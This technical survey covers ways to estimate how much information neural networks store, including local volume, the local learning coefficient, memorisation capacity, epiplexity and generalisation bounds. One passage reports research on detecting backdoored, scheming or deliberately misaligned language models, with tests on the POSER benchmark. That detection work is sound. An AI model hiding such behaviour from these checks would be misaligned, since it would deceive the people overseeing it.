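Bernstein and Yue's measure gives the same value to every network that fits the same labels. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) get a value for one trained network from its *local volume*, the probability that a network with randomly drawn starting weights behaves almost exactly like it. The negative logarithm of the local volume is an information content, but for a much smaller region than Bernstein and Yue's, containing only the trained network's close neighbours.

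"Almost exactly" means that the KL divergence between the trained network's outputs and its neighbour's, averaged over held-out inputs, is below 0.01 nats. Unlike the training loss, this divergence needs no labels and is zero at the trained weights, so it also works for a network that hasn't reached a minimum of the loss.

The method has four steps:

1. Start at the trained weights and pick a random direction in weight space.
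2. Move along a straight line and find the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches 0.01 nats.
3. Add up the probability that the initialisation distribution assigns along this line out to r. With n weights, a point at distance s counts in proportion to sⁿ⁻¹, because a narrow cone around the line widens as it moves away from the centre.
4. Repeat for 100 to 3,000 directions and take the average.

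Ordinary volume would be simpler, but it is often infinite. In a set of handwritten digits, for instance, some pixels are always blank, so the weights connected to them can take any value without changing the outputs. Measuring volume under the initialisation distribution avoids this problem, because the total cannot exceed 1.

Straight lines cannot reach the whole region. In the earlier two-weight network, for example, a straight line soon leaves the curve of perfect solutions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that this makes the estimate too small, but argues that a local measure may still be more useful because the true volume may be infinite and may include networks with different test losses.

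### Why random directions miss most of the volume

Suppose a network has a million weights, and the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit from its center along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of the two lengths. But a line from the center in a random direction typically leaves the ellipsoid after about 1.4 units, because it runs partly along the short axes. Volume grows as the millionth power of the radius, so an estimate based on that distance is too small by a factor of about 10^850,000.

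The average over all possible directions would still be correct, but it depends on rare directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes, and no feasible sample would contain one. A typical direction measures the average curvature, which is the Fisher trace divided by the number of weights, and the trace is a poor substitute for volume.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by *preconditioning*: they sample flat directions more often, then correct for the uneven sampling. If the sampling matched the ellipsoid perfectly, every direction would give the exact volume. That would require the full curvature matrix, but Adam's running average of each weight's squared gradient already gives a rough estimate of that weight's curvature. Dividing each component of a random direction by the square root of this average (plus a small constant) tilts the direction towards the flatter weights.

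In a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, the averages kept by the Adam optimizer worked about as well as the exact curvature for each weight. The full Hessian hardly helped, which surprised Scherlis and Belrose. They suggest that the flattest directions at the centre may not align exactly with the longest directions of the region.

As with Bernstein and Yue's sampling, Markov's inequality makes a large overestimate of the probability very unlikely. Since the estimates here differ by thousands or millions of powers of ten, the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the more accurate. This makes preconditioners easy to compare, but doesn't show how far even the best one's estimate falls below the true probability.

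### Thirty-nine bits per weight

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. For the version with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability at about 10^(−3.6×10⁸). This corresponds to an information content of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight.

The estimate of 1.2 billion bits is larger than the network itself, which takes up about 0.5 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, so it cannot be the length of the network's shortest description. The estimate is too high partly because the method underestimates the volume, and a smaller volume means more bits. The initialisation distribution is also an inefficient code for weights that have grown during training. A weight six initial standard deviations from zero takes 18 more nats (26 bits) than a weight near zero stored to the same precision.

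The choice of 0.01 nats matters much less. Raising the cutoff tenfold would lower the estimate by only about 1.7 bits per weight. The choice of inputs causes an error in the other direction, because Scherlis and Belrose measured the KL divergence on just 20 passages of text, totaling 10,926 tokens. A weight that matters only for other text seems free to vary, which makes the volume seem larger.

### Overfitted networks and hidden behaviour

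Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers if the errors are similar. Pythia's local volume fell steeply at the start of training and then roughly exponentially, as we would expect if the network were storing more and more information.

To test overfitting, Scherlis and Belrose trained image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" some of the training by adding a loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted its ordinary training images but did worse on new ones. For much of training, its local volume was larger than the normal network's, apparently because the extra term slowed its learning. At around 30,000 steps, its volume dropped below the normal network's, just as its loss on new images began to diverge. They also found this difference when they measured volume on the ordinary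 training images, on which the two networks performed indistinguishably.

This result led Scherlis and Belrose to hope that local volume could eventually help detect backdoors, scheming or other hidden behaviour in AI models. In their view, a model doing extra reasoning should be more complex than one that simply behaves as it appears to, and so should occupy a smaller region.

EleutherAI, the research organisation where the method was developed, has since tested it on POSER, a benchmark that includes deliberately misaligned language models. Adding random noise to the activations separated misaligned models from aligned ones, as earlier work had found. Adding noise to the weights did not, and on average it changed the misaligned models slightly less than the aligned ones. The team also tried to flag individual anomalous inputs, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is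 perfect. Treating a small local volume as a sign of an anomaly scored 0.38, a more elaborate version scored 0.57, and a method based on activations scored 0.76.

An earlier experiment by EleutherAI had also been discouraging. In random networks, adding layers or enlarging the weights did not reduce local volume, although both should make the functions more complex. In networks trained on modular addition, two activation functions gave similar volumes but different rates of success. After these results, the team said it had no plans to pursue the method further. Its explanation is that the weights are a "complex and holistic" compression of the data, so the network's sensitivity to changes in them is hard to interpret.

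### The local learning coefficient

Another approach is to measure how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter, without trying to find the volume itself. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which many settings of the weights can give the same outputs. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at that minimum. As ε goes to zero,

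$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, named the exponent λ and proposed a way to estimate it in large networks.

If a model has d weights and the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is d/2. For example, with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a circle with area πε, so λ = 1. With a loss of w₁²w₂⁴, the region is a cross whose arms run along both axes, and λ is only ¼. The table shows how many bits it takes to specify each region within a square from −1 to 1.

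| Tolerance ε | Loss w₁² + w₂² | Loss w₁²w₂⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.0 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 0.0001 | 13.6 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 0.000001 | 20.3 bits | 4.0 bits |

Once the tolerance ε is small, each halving of it adds about λ bits. λ gives this rate but not the total, which also depends on the constant c. Its advantage is that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues prove, so rescaling a network's layers cannot alter it.

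To estimate λ, they draw random weights near the trained ones, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left[-\tau L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right]$$

where L is the average training loss, w\* are the trained weights, τ sets how strongly the draws favour low loss, and γ keeps them close to w\*. If the volume law holds and γ has little effect, the loss of these draws exceeds the loss at w\* by λ/τ on average. Multiplying the measured excess by τ therefore gives λ. The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes ordinary training steps on small batches and adds random noise to each.

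Such estimates can be checked, though no check covers transformers directly. Theory gives the exact λ for deep linear networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several sampling methods on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights and found that methods with adaptive step sizes were the most accurate. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ.

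### From λ to a description length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to the length of a two-part message like Hinton and van Camp's, which here describes a model and then n data points. The message is longer than it would be if both parties already knew the true data distribution, and their Theorem 1 says that for some code the excess is

$$R_n=\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+\text{terms that stay bounded}$$

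The proof builds the code as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions such that every distribution the model can produce is within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list.
2. They give each entry a codeword of length ln(V_total/V), where V_total is the volume of the whole weight space and V is the volume of weights that come within ε of that entry. Distributions that occupy more of the weight space thus get shorter names.
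3. Using an entry that is off by ε adds about nε nats to the encoded data. They choose ε proportional to 1/n, so this cost stays bounded however much data there is.
4. With this ε, the volume law makes the codeword about λ ln n nats long.

For a regular model, in which every weight has its own effect on the outputs, the excess is the classical (d/2) ln n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of data points. With a million data points, a regular model with 1,000 weights has an excess of about 6,900 nats, while a singular one with λ = 100 has about 1,400.

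The theorem requires that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, that no outcome has a probability near zero, and that the data points are independent. Words in a text are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one data point. They say the theory does not yet cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In large networks, the bounded terms could also be far larger than λ ln n, since "bounded" only means that they don't grow with n.

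A less formal argument leads from λ to *quantisation*, which stores each weight as the nearest value on a fixed grid. If the grid spacing is h, each cell has volume hᵈ. Setting this equal to V(ε) and ignoring constants gives the number of bits per weight:

$$b\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

For the two losses in the table, at a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives 6.6 and 1.7 bits per weight. But a grid cell with the right volume may not fit inside the region. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, λ is ½, and the formula gives an average of 3.3 bits per weight. A grid with the same spacing for both weights needs about 6.6, because it stores w₂ as finely as w₁. Ordinary quantisation can therefore take many more bits than the formula gives.

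### Quantising Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model at different stages of training, they looked for the smallest number of grid values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats per token. They chose this tolerance because the loss began to rise steeply there. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

The number of grid values needed rose with the estimated λ, and straight lines fitted the results with an R² of about 0.98. The researchers left out all checkpoints after step 90,000, because the original training seemed to become unstable, and excluded some of the remaining points from the fits. Strictly, the formula predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values, rises linearly with λ, but the two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

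A more serious limitation is that both quantities tend to rise during training. Plotting the number of grid values against the training step gives similar curves, so the close fit could mostly reflect this shared trend. Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with smaller factors, the models generally became harder to compress as λ rose, but for the largest model this levelled off late in training. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave the expected results, while adding noise of a fixed size gave more complicated ones.

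Urdshals and colleagues report several limitations of their λ estimates. The theorems that justify the sampling method rely on conditions that not all neural networks meet. The estimates also change with τ, and the only theoretically justified value of τ made the sampling unstable. With the settings they used, λ came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, a result they list under "unrealistic values for large networks". They therefore compare λ only between training stages of a single model, using the same settings.

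### Half the weights, or a few hundred?

Scherlis and Belrose also measured how quickly local volume shrank as they varied their cutoff. In Pythia 31M, it shrank as if λ were half the number of weights, or about 15 million. This is the largest value λ can have, and it is tens of thousands of times larger than the learning-coefficient estimates.

They offer two possible explanations. KL divergence from the trained network may be a stricter criterion than training loss, with fewer flat directions, or the Gaussian distribution may matter because it limits how far flat directions extend. The second explanation is hard to accept because a flat direction with the same limited width at every tolerance makes the volume depend less on the tolerance, which should lower the exponent.

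The straight-line method is a likelier cause. Along almost any random line, the KL divergence grows as the square of the distance, so quadrupling the cutoff ε doubles r. Since volume depends on rⁿ, the estimate scales as ε^(n/2) regardless of how many directions are flat. Only lines almost entirely within the flat directions would reveal them, and random sampling doesn't find such lines.

Their own image classifier shows that the exponent cannot be right. They measured its KL divergence on 1,024 images in ten classes. Each image contributes at most nine directions to the Fisher matrix, so at most 9,216 independent combinations of the classifier's 3.4 million weights can affect its outputs to first order. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, prove that λ is half the number of these combinations, provided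 that this number stays constant near the trained weights. Under that condition, λ is at most 4,608, but the volume estimates for this network scaled as if λ were about 1.7 million.

The low estimates have a bias of their own. For a quadratic loss with curvatures μᵢ, Ji and colleagues show that the sampling method gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\tau\mu_i}{\tau\mu_i+\gamma}$$

A direction adds nearly ½ to the estimate if its curvature is well above γ/τ, and almost nothing if it is well below. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and τ = 30, so the threshold is a curvature of 10. Their estimate therefore largely leaves out directions much flatter than that, even if the loss depends on them.

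Ji and colleagues calculated the curvatures for each of the 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the 1-billion-weight Pythia, on a bracket-matching task. They used KL divergence as the cost, as Scherlis and Belrose did, and still found that most directions had little effect on it. As they lowered the threshold for counting a direction as curved, the count kept rising, because no clear gap separated curved directions from flat ones. Any single value of λ for such a model therefore depends on the chosen resolution.

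They also found that under standard settings, the random draws move each weight by several times its typical size and change the model's predictions, so they cover a much wider area than the one in which the network behaves the same. Tightening γ enough to prevent this made the result depend almost entirely on γ.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest combining the two approaches. Langevin sampling at a series of temperatures can give the volume as well as its rate of change. It would be much slower than their method, but it could show how far their estimates are from the true volume. For a model like Pythia, the samples would first have to stay within the region being measured.

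## How many bits per weight do networks store?

A network can lower its loss on data with no pattern only by storing the data. The most it can store this way is its *memorisation capacity*. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight in transformers. That is far less than the 16 bits each weight takes up, and less than a tenth of the 39 bits per weight implied by local volume in Pythia.

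### Filling a network with random strings

The training data are strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each string 704, and no rule can predict a token from the ones before it. After training, the researchers calculate how many bits the strings would take in a code based on the network's predictions. For example, if the network gives every correct token a probability of one half, a string takes only 64 bits, so the other 640 must be in the weights.

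The networks used the GPT-2 design, with one to eight layers and 100,000 to 20 million weights, and trained for a million steps in batches of 2,048 strings. They memorised small training sets completely. With larger sets, the amount they memorised levelled off at a ceiling that rose with the number of weights. A network with 6.86 million weights reached about 25 million bits, enough for 36,000 complete strings. Across all sizes, the ceiling rose by about 3.64 bits for each additional weight, although individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per weight.

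To check the estimate, Morris and colleagues kept the number of strings at 4,096 and varied their length. They predicted that a network would store all the data if it fit within the network's capacity, and would otherwise fill that capacity. Their predictions were off by 1.7% on average. With 16-token strings, the data contained 721,000 bits and the network stored 715,000. With 256-token strings, the data contained 11.5 million bits, the predicted capacity was 2.45 million and the network stored 2.44 million.

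Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

All these values are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. Training length also matters. With 8 million strings, one network had stored only about half as much after a million steps as it did with smaller sets, although it had seen each string about 256 times. (The paper gives this network's usual total as about 3.6 million bits, which must be a slip, since it would be less than half a bit per weight.)

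The direct measurements cover models with up to 20 million weights. If the same rate holds for a model with 8 billion weights, its capacity is about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. At that capacity, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token.

### Memorisation and generalisation in real text

With real text, a correct prediction doesn't prove that the network stored the passage. A network that has learned arithmetic can complete "2¹⁰⁰ =" without having seen the answer. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the network with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. Their estimate of the *unintended memorisation* of a passage x comes to

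$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x)=\max\left(0,\;\log_2\frac{p_{\text{network}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage. A network that needs only 150 has memorised 50 bits, while one that needs 230 has memorised none. Any other information the network has about the passage counts as generalisation.

They trained networks on different amounts of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, cut into 64-token passages with duplicates removed. As the training set grew, unintended memorisation rose until it was close to the capacity measured with random strings. With still more text it fell, which they attribute to the network replacing details of single passages with patterns that many passages share. The weights did not necessarily hold less information overall, because the patterns also take up space, and the method doesn't measure how much.

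The split between memorisation and generalisation depends on the reference model. A better reference model predicts more of each passage, so less counts as memorised. The reference models had also been trained on the same passages as the networks, among many others, so anything that a network and its reference model had both memorised counts as generalisation.

Morris and colleagues also gave the networks the first 32 tokens of training passages to complete. Networks with very small training sets completed all of them exactly. With large sets, the success rate fell almost to the rate for passages outside the training set, so the networks probably completed the remaining passages because the text was predictable. A few passages with rare tokens were exceptions. In one network trained on mostly English text, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the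 network could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token.

There is some indirect evidence that capacity keeps growing with size. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that uses the ratio of capacity to training data to predict how reliably the loss on a passage shows whether the network trained on it. For networks with 1.5 billion weights and three sizes of training set, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

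### Why other studies find fewer bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, measured a lower capacity for facts than for random strings, around 2 bits per weight. This is not surprising, because a network that stores facts presumably also uses some weights for the language that expresses them.

Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 bits per weight in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a study of "grokking", in which a network fits its training data long before it succeeds on new examples. In *Local Redundancy*, a study of how well networks can keep learning new tasks, Cheng (2026) measured 1.0 bits per weight for an image classifier and 1.7 for a network that forecasts time series.

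| Study | Weights | What counts as stored | Passes through the data | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 100,000 to 20 million | every token of a random string | hundreds to over 100,000 | 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | 5,600 to 20,700 | one random label per input | up to 5,000 | 0.785 |
| Cheng, images | 5.47 million | one random label per image | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Cheng, time series | 2.26 million | 672 random numbers per sample | 1,000 | 1.7 |

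Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers to output one of 115 labels for each input of four random tokens, and counted only the information in the label, which is 6.8 bits. Their training method is a likelier main reason for the low value than the small size of their networks, because the smallest network in Morris and colleagues' table, with 80,000 weights, stored 3.9 bits per weight. Song and Ye used dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training, and strong weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step. Without updates from the training examples to counter this decay, a weight loses 63% of its value in 1,000 steps, so the network has to keep relearning what it has stored.

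Cheng's image classifier had to memorise a random label, chosen from 1,000 classes, for each of 819,200 drawings of rectangles and circles. The labels contain about 8.2 million bits, or 1.5 bits per weight, so the experiment could not have shown a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight even if the network had one. Cheng also used only one size of training set, so it is unclear whether the network would have stored more with a larger one.

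For the time series, the counting rule matters most. The targets were random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and a real number has endless digits, so the data have no fixed total of bits. Cheng credits the network with ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits per number, where σ² is the variance of the targets and D is the network's mean squared error. The result of 1.7 bits per weight corresponds to about 2.8 bits per number, or a mean squared error equal to 2% of the variance. Halving the typical size of the errors would add 0.6 bits per weight. The training set was so small that 1,000 passes took only about 2,000 steps, while Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps.

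Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much of the gap each explains. But every value in the table is a lower bound for one design under one training method, so the smaller values don't contradict the 3.6 figure.

These figures are all capacities, and a network does not have to use all of its capacity. In Song and Ye's main task, division modulo 113, memorising the answers to half of all possible problems would take about 43,000 bits, which they estimate would fill a network with 55,000 weights. Networks slightly smaller than this solved nearly all the training problems and nearly all the new ones, so they must have found a shorter solution than memorising the answers. Some networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the answers also learned the general rule without memorising first.

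### Information from the loss curve

To estimate what a network has learned from real data, one can avoid coding the weights altogether. In *prequential* coding, a sender and a receiver both have the inputs and start with the same untrained network:

1. The sender transmits the labels of the first batch, using a code based on the network's current predictions.
2. Both train their copies of the network on that batch, which gives them identical new weights.
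3. They repeat this with the next batch until the receiver has all the labels and the trained network.

Suppose 40,000 labels from ten equally common classes arrive in four batches of 10,000, and a network's average loss per label on each batch, before training on it, is 2.3, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 nats. Sending the labels this way takes 42,000 nats, compared with 92,000 without the network.

Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier compared prequential codes with variational codes in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). A variational code sends noisy weights, as Hinton and van Camp proposed, and training minimises the length of the whole message. Even so, the prequential codes were much shorter. So when a code for the weights takes more nats than the labels, as Achille and colleagues observed in typical deep networks, the code may be inefficient, and the network may still have learned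 a pattern that compresses the labels well.

Blier and Ollivier also found that under a variational code, random labels leave no information in the weights. Networks do memorise random labels in other experiments, where training minimises a different quantity. A variational code adds one nat to the message for each nat in the weights, which corresponds to β = 1 in Achille and Soatto's random-label tests. Storing a random label in the weights then takes at least as many nats as it saves, and usually more because the code is imperfect. The shortest message therefore contains the labels themselves and leaves the weights as random as they were before training.

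Ordinary training doesn't penalize information in the weights, so storing a label always lowers the loss. The resulting network is a very inefficient way to send its data. Morris and colleagues' network with 6.86 million weights takes up 110 million bits at 16 bits per weight, more than four times the 25 million bits of random tokens it stores.

A prequential message describes the labels and the network together. To estimate the network's share, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, subtract the number of bits the same data would take with the final network's predictions:

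$$|P_{\text{preq}}|\approx\sum_i\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)}\right]$$

Here Zᵢ is the i-th piece of training data and Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that piece. If the network trains only on fresh data, the result is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. In the example with four batches, this is 42,000 − 16,000, or 26,000 nats.

This estimate describes one particular network, but it is not a guaranteed bound. Each of the two code lengths may be longer than necessary, so their difference can be too large or too small. The estimate is also ambiguous if the network overfits. Suppose a network memorises random labels over many passes. Its final loss on those labels is close to zero, so the formula counts all of them as information in the network, but its loss on fresh labels never falls, so the area under that curve indicates that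 the network has learned nothing.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues want to measure only the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They call this *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". Let X be the whole dataset, and consider all programs P that can generate samples and calculate probabilities within a time limit T. The best program minimises the total length of a two-part message:

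$$P^{*}=\underset{P}{\arg\min}\left\{|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\},\qquad S_T(X)=|P^{*}|$$

The epiplexity S_T is the length of this program in bits. The time-bounded entropy is the length of the other part of the message, the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with the program. It measures what still looks random to a learner with that time limit.

The best program for random strings is a very short one that treats all strings as equally likely, so almost all the information in them is entropy. The random strings that fill Morris and colleagues' networks to capacity therefore have almost no epiplexity. A short program and a short seed produce the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, but no learner with realistic computing power can discover the pattern, so this output also has almost no epiplexity.

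Finzi and colleagues showed the difference with three simple rules for updating a row of 64 black or white cells. They applied each rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained transformers to predict the final row from the first. The networks quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and only this rule gave high epiplexity.

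Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among trained networks of different sizes and estimate the length of each. The prequential formula is the easier way to do this. Their more rigorous method, *requential* coding, uses a teacher network that trains on the real data and a student that trains only on text, images or other data generated by the teacher. The sender doesn't need to transmit any particular sample, because any typical one from the teacher will do. The cost of each sample is therefore only about the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions:

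$$|P_{\text{req}}|\approx\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\left(P_i^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_i^{\text{student}}\right)$$

This is similar to the saving in Hinton and van Camp's scheme, except that the randomness is in the training data instead of the weights. The receiver can rebuild the student exactly without the teacher, so the sum is the length of an actual code for the trained student. One can find this length by training both networks, without carrying out the coding. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), this takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training if the teacher has the same design as the student. Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than this length, but the two methods usually ranked similar datasets in the same order.

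In their main measurement, they compared web text, records of chess games and CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images. They used the same computing budget for each dataset and trained networks with up to 160 million weights. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in each dataset. The images contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was randomness, such as the exact values of individual pixels.

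For a trillion tokens and a budget comparable to that of a large language model, they relied on published formulas for how loss falls with more data and larger networks. Text again came out highest and images lowest. With unlimited computing power, these formulas say that the loss after t tokens exceeds its minimum by (t/D₀)^(−β), where D₀ and β are constants that depend on the kind of data. The area between this curve and its value after D tokens is

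$$S_\infty=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\,\beta}\,D^{\,1-\beta}$$

If β is 0.3, doubling the amount of data raises the epiplexity by about 62%. Unlike the smaller experiments, this result uses the prequential estimate and assumes that the formulas hold at untested scales.

Epiplexity is a property of a dataset and a computing budget, so it doesn't measure how much a network can store or how much a particular network has stored. It can also change with the order of the data. For chess games, epiplexity was higher when each record gave the final position before the moves than after them, because the network had to work out how the game could have reached that position.

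More computing power usually raises epiplexity, since the network can learn more of the structure, but it can also lower it. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some networks write out the intermediate rows, while others predicted the final row directly and had to learn increasingly complicated shortcuts. With a small computing budget, the networks that wrote out the rows did worse. Above a certain budget they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule step by step, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply.

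## Does a network that stores less information generalise better?

The question covers three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that a network with little information in its weights must have a small gap between training and test error, and this is a theorem. The second is that, of two networks, the one with less information does better on new data, but rankings based on information often fail in experiments. The third is that a network has to store little to do well, but researchers have constructed learning problems in which every accurate learner has to store a lot.

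### A limit on the gap

Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, as it does when one counts errors. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for n independent training examples

$$\left|\,\mathbb E\left[L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}}\right]\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{I(w;D)}{2n}}$$

where the average is over training sets and any randomness in training. The proof compares a network's own training set D with a fresh dataset of the same size. On the fresh data, the average loss equals the test loss in expectation, because the weights don't depend on those examples. The mutual information I(w;D) is the KL divergence between the two situations, weights paired with their own training set and weights paired with an unrelated one. For fixed weights, an average of n losses has a standard deviation of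 at most 1/(2√n), so only a large divergence can shift it far.

With 50,000 training images, 500 nats of mutual information limit the average gap to 7 percentage points, and 5,000 nats limit it to 22. At 100,000 nats the limit is 100 points, which every network meets. Halving the limit requires cutting the information to a quarter or using four times as many examples.

Nobody can calculate I(w;D), the information that the weights hold about the training data, for a real network. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that it can be infinite under deterministic training, which makes the generalisation bound useless. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) instead uses the information that the weights hold about each single example. If a learner outputs the exact average of 100 independent draws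 from a normal distribution, the average holds infinitely many nats about the full set of draws but only 0.005 nats about any one of them.

### Bounds for real networks

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the mutual information with a KL divergence that can be calculated, but for years they gave deep networks error limits above 100%. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used gradient descent to minimise the bound itself, and obtained meaningful limits for networks with millions of weights trained on at most a tenth as many examples. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), these were the first such limits for deep networks on MNIST. They apply to a network whose weights are sampled with noise, not to the one that ordinary training produces.

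Compression gives a bound without noise. If a network h fits in a file of C bits, then with probability at least 1−δ,

$$L_{\text{test}}(h)\;\le\;L_{\text{train}}(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here m is the number of independent training examples and Δ is the range of the loss. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied this bound to networks of the GPT-2 design. A language model's loss has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with uniform guessing. Spreading 5% of the probability evenly over about 50,000 tokens gives every token a probability of at least one in a million, so the loss cannot exceed 20 bits.

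The words in a document depend on one another, so m, the number of independent samples, had to be the number of documents. That is far smaller than the number of tokens, so the model had to be compressed extremely. Lotfi and colleagues kept the random starting weights, which a receiver can rebuild from a seed, and let training change them only through a much shorter list of numbers. The compressed file contains that list and a few settings. For a model with 124 million weights, the resulting upper limit on expected loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The compressed model's measured loss on new text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. An ordinary model of the same design had a loss of only 4.35 bits, but its limit was 70.76, which is worse than guessing and so gives no useful guarantee.

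The limits depended on structure in the data. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each sequence, the limits got worse, and the limit on the share of wrong next-token predictions was no longer low enough to rule out random guessing.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens instead of documents. For each position in the training text, they keep the preceding words fixed and consider the model's expected loss on a newly drawn next token. The differences between the expected and actual losses are the steps of a martingale, which means each averages zero given everything before it. A concentration inequality for martingales therefore gives a bound without assuming that the tokens are independent. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the file can be so large that storing each weight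 in 2 bits is enough compression, and the training procedure need not change.

| Model | Weights | Examples counted | Limit (bits per token) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained in compressed form | 124 million | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Same | 849 million | documents | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, compressed after training | 124 million | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Same | 774 million | tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
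| LLaMA2, compressed after training | 7 billion | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Same | 70 billion | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

GPT-2's limit of 7.6 bits is lower, and so better, than word frequencies alone could give. Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same kind of limit for Markov chains, which predict each token from a table of the few tokens before it. The best chain's limit was 10.5 bits, and chains that used more preceding tokens had worse limits because their tables were larger.

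The token-level guarantee, however, covers only new continuations of contexts from the training text, not new contexts. It doesn't cover a conversation on a topic absent from the training data, for example. A good limit still requires some generalisation, because a model that had only memorised the text would fail wherever several continuations are plausible.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the same kind of guarantee. For a model with N weights stored in b bits each, trained on D tokens from a vocabulary of V, they limit the gap to

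$$\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\,\mathcal C}+\text{loss added by rounding},\qquad \mathcal C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term now grows in proportion to the stored information per token instead of its square root, which tightens the limit when that amount is well below one nat. With 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and V = 50,000, 𝒞 is about 0.10 and the whole limit is about 1.7 nats per token. (Finzi and colleagues round 𝒞 up and get 1.8.) For comparison, the training loss is around 2 nats per token, and guessing uniformly gives about 11.

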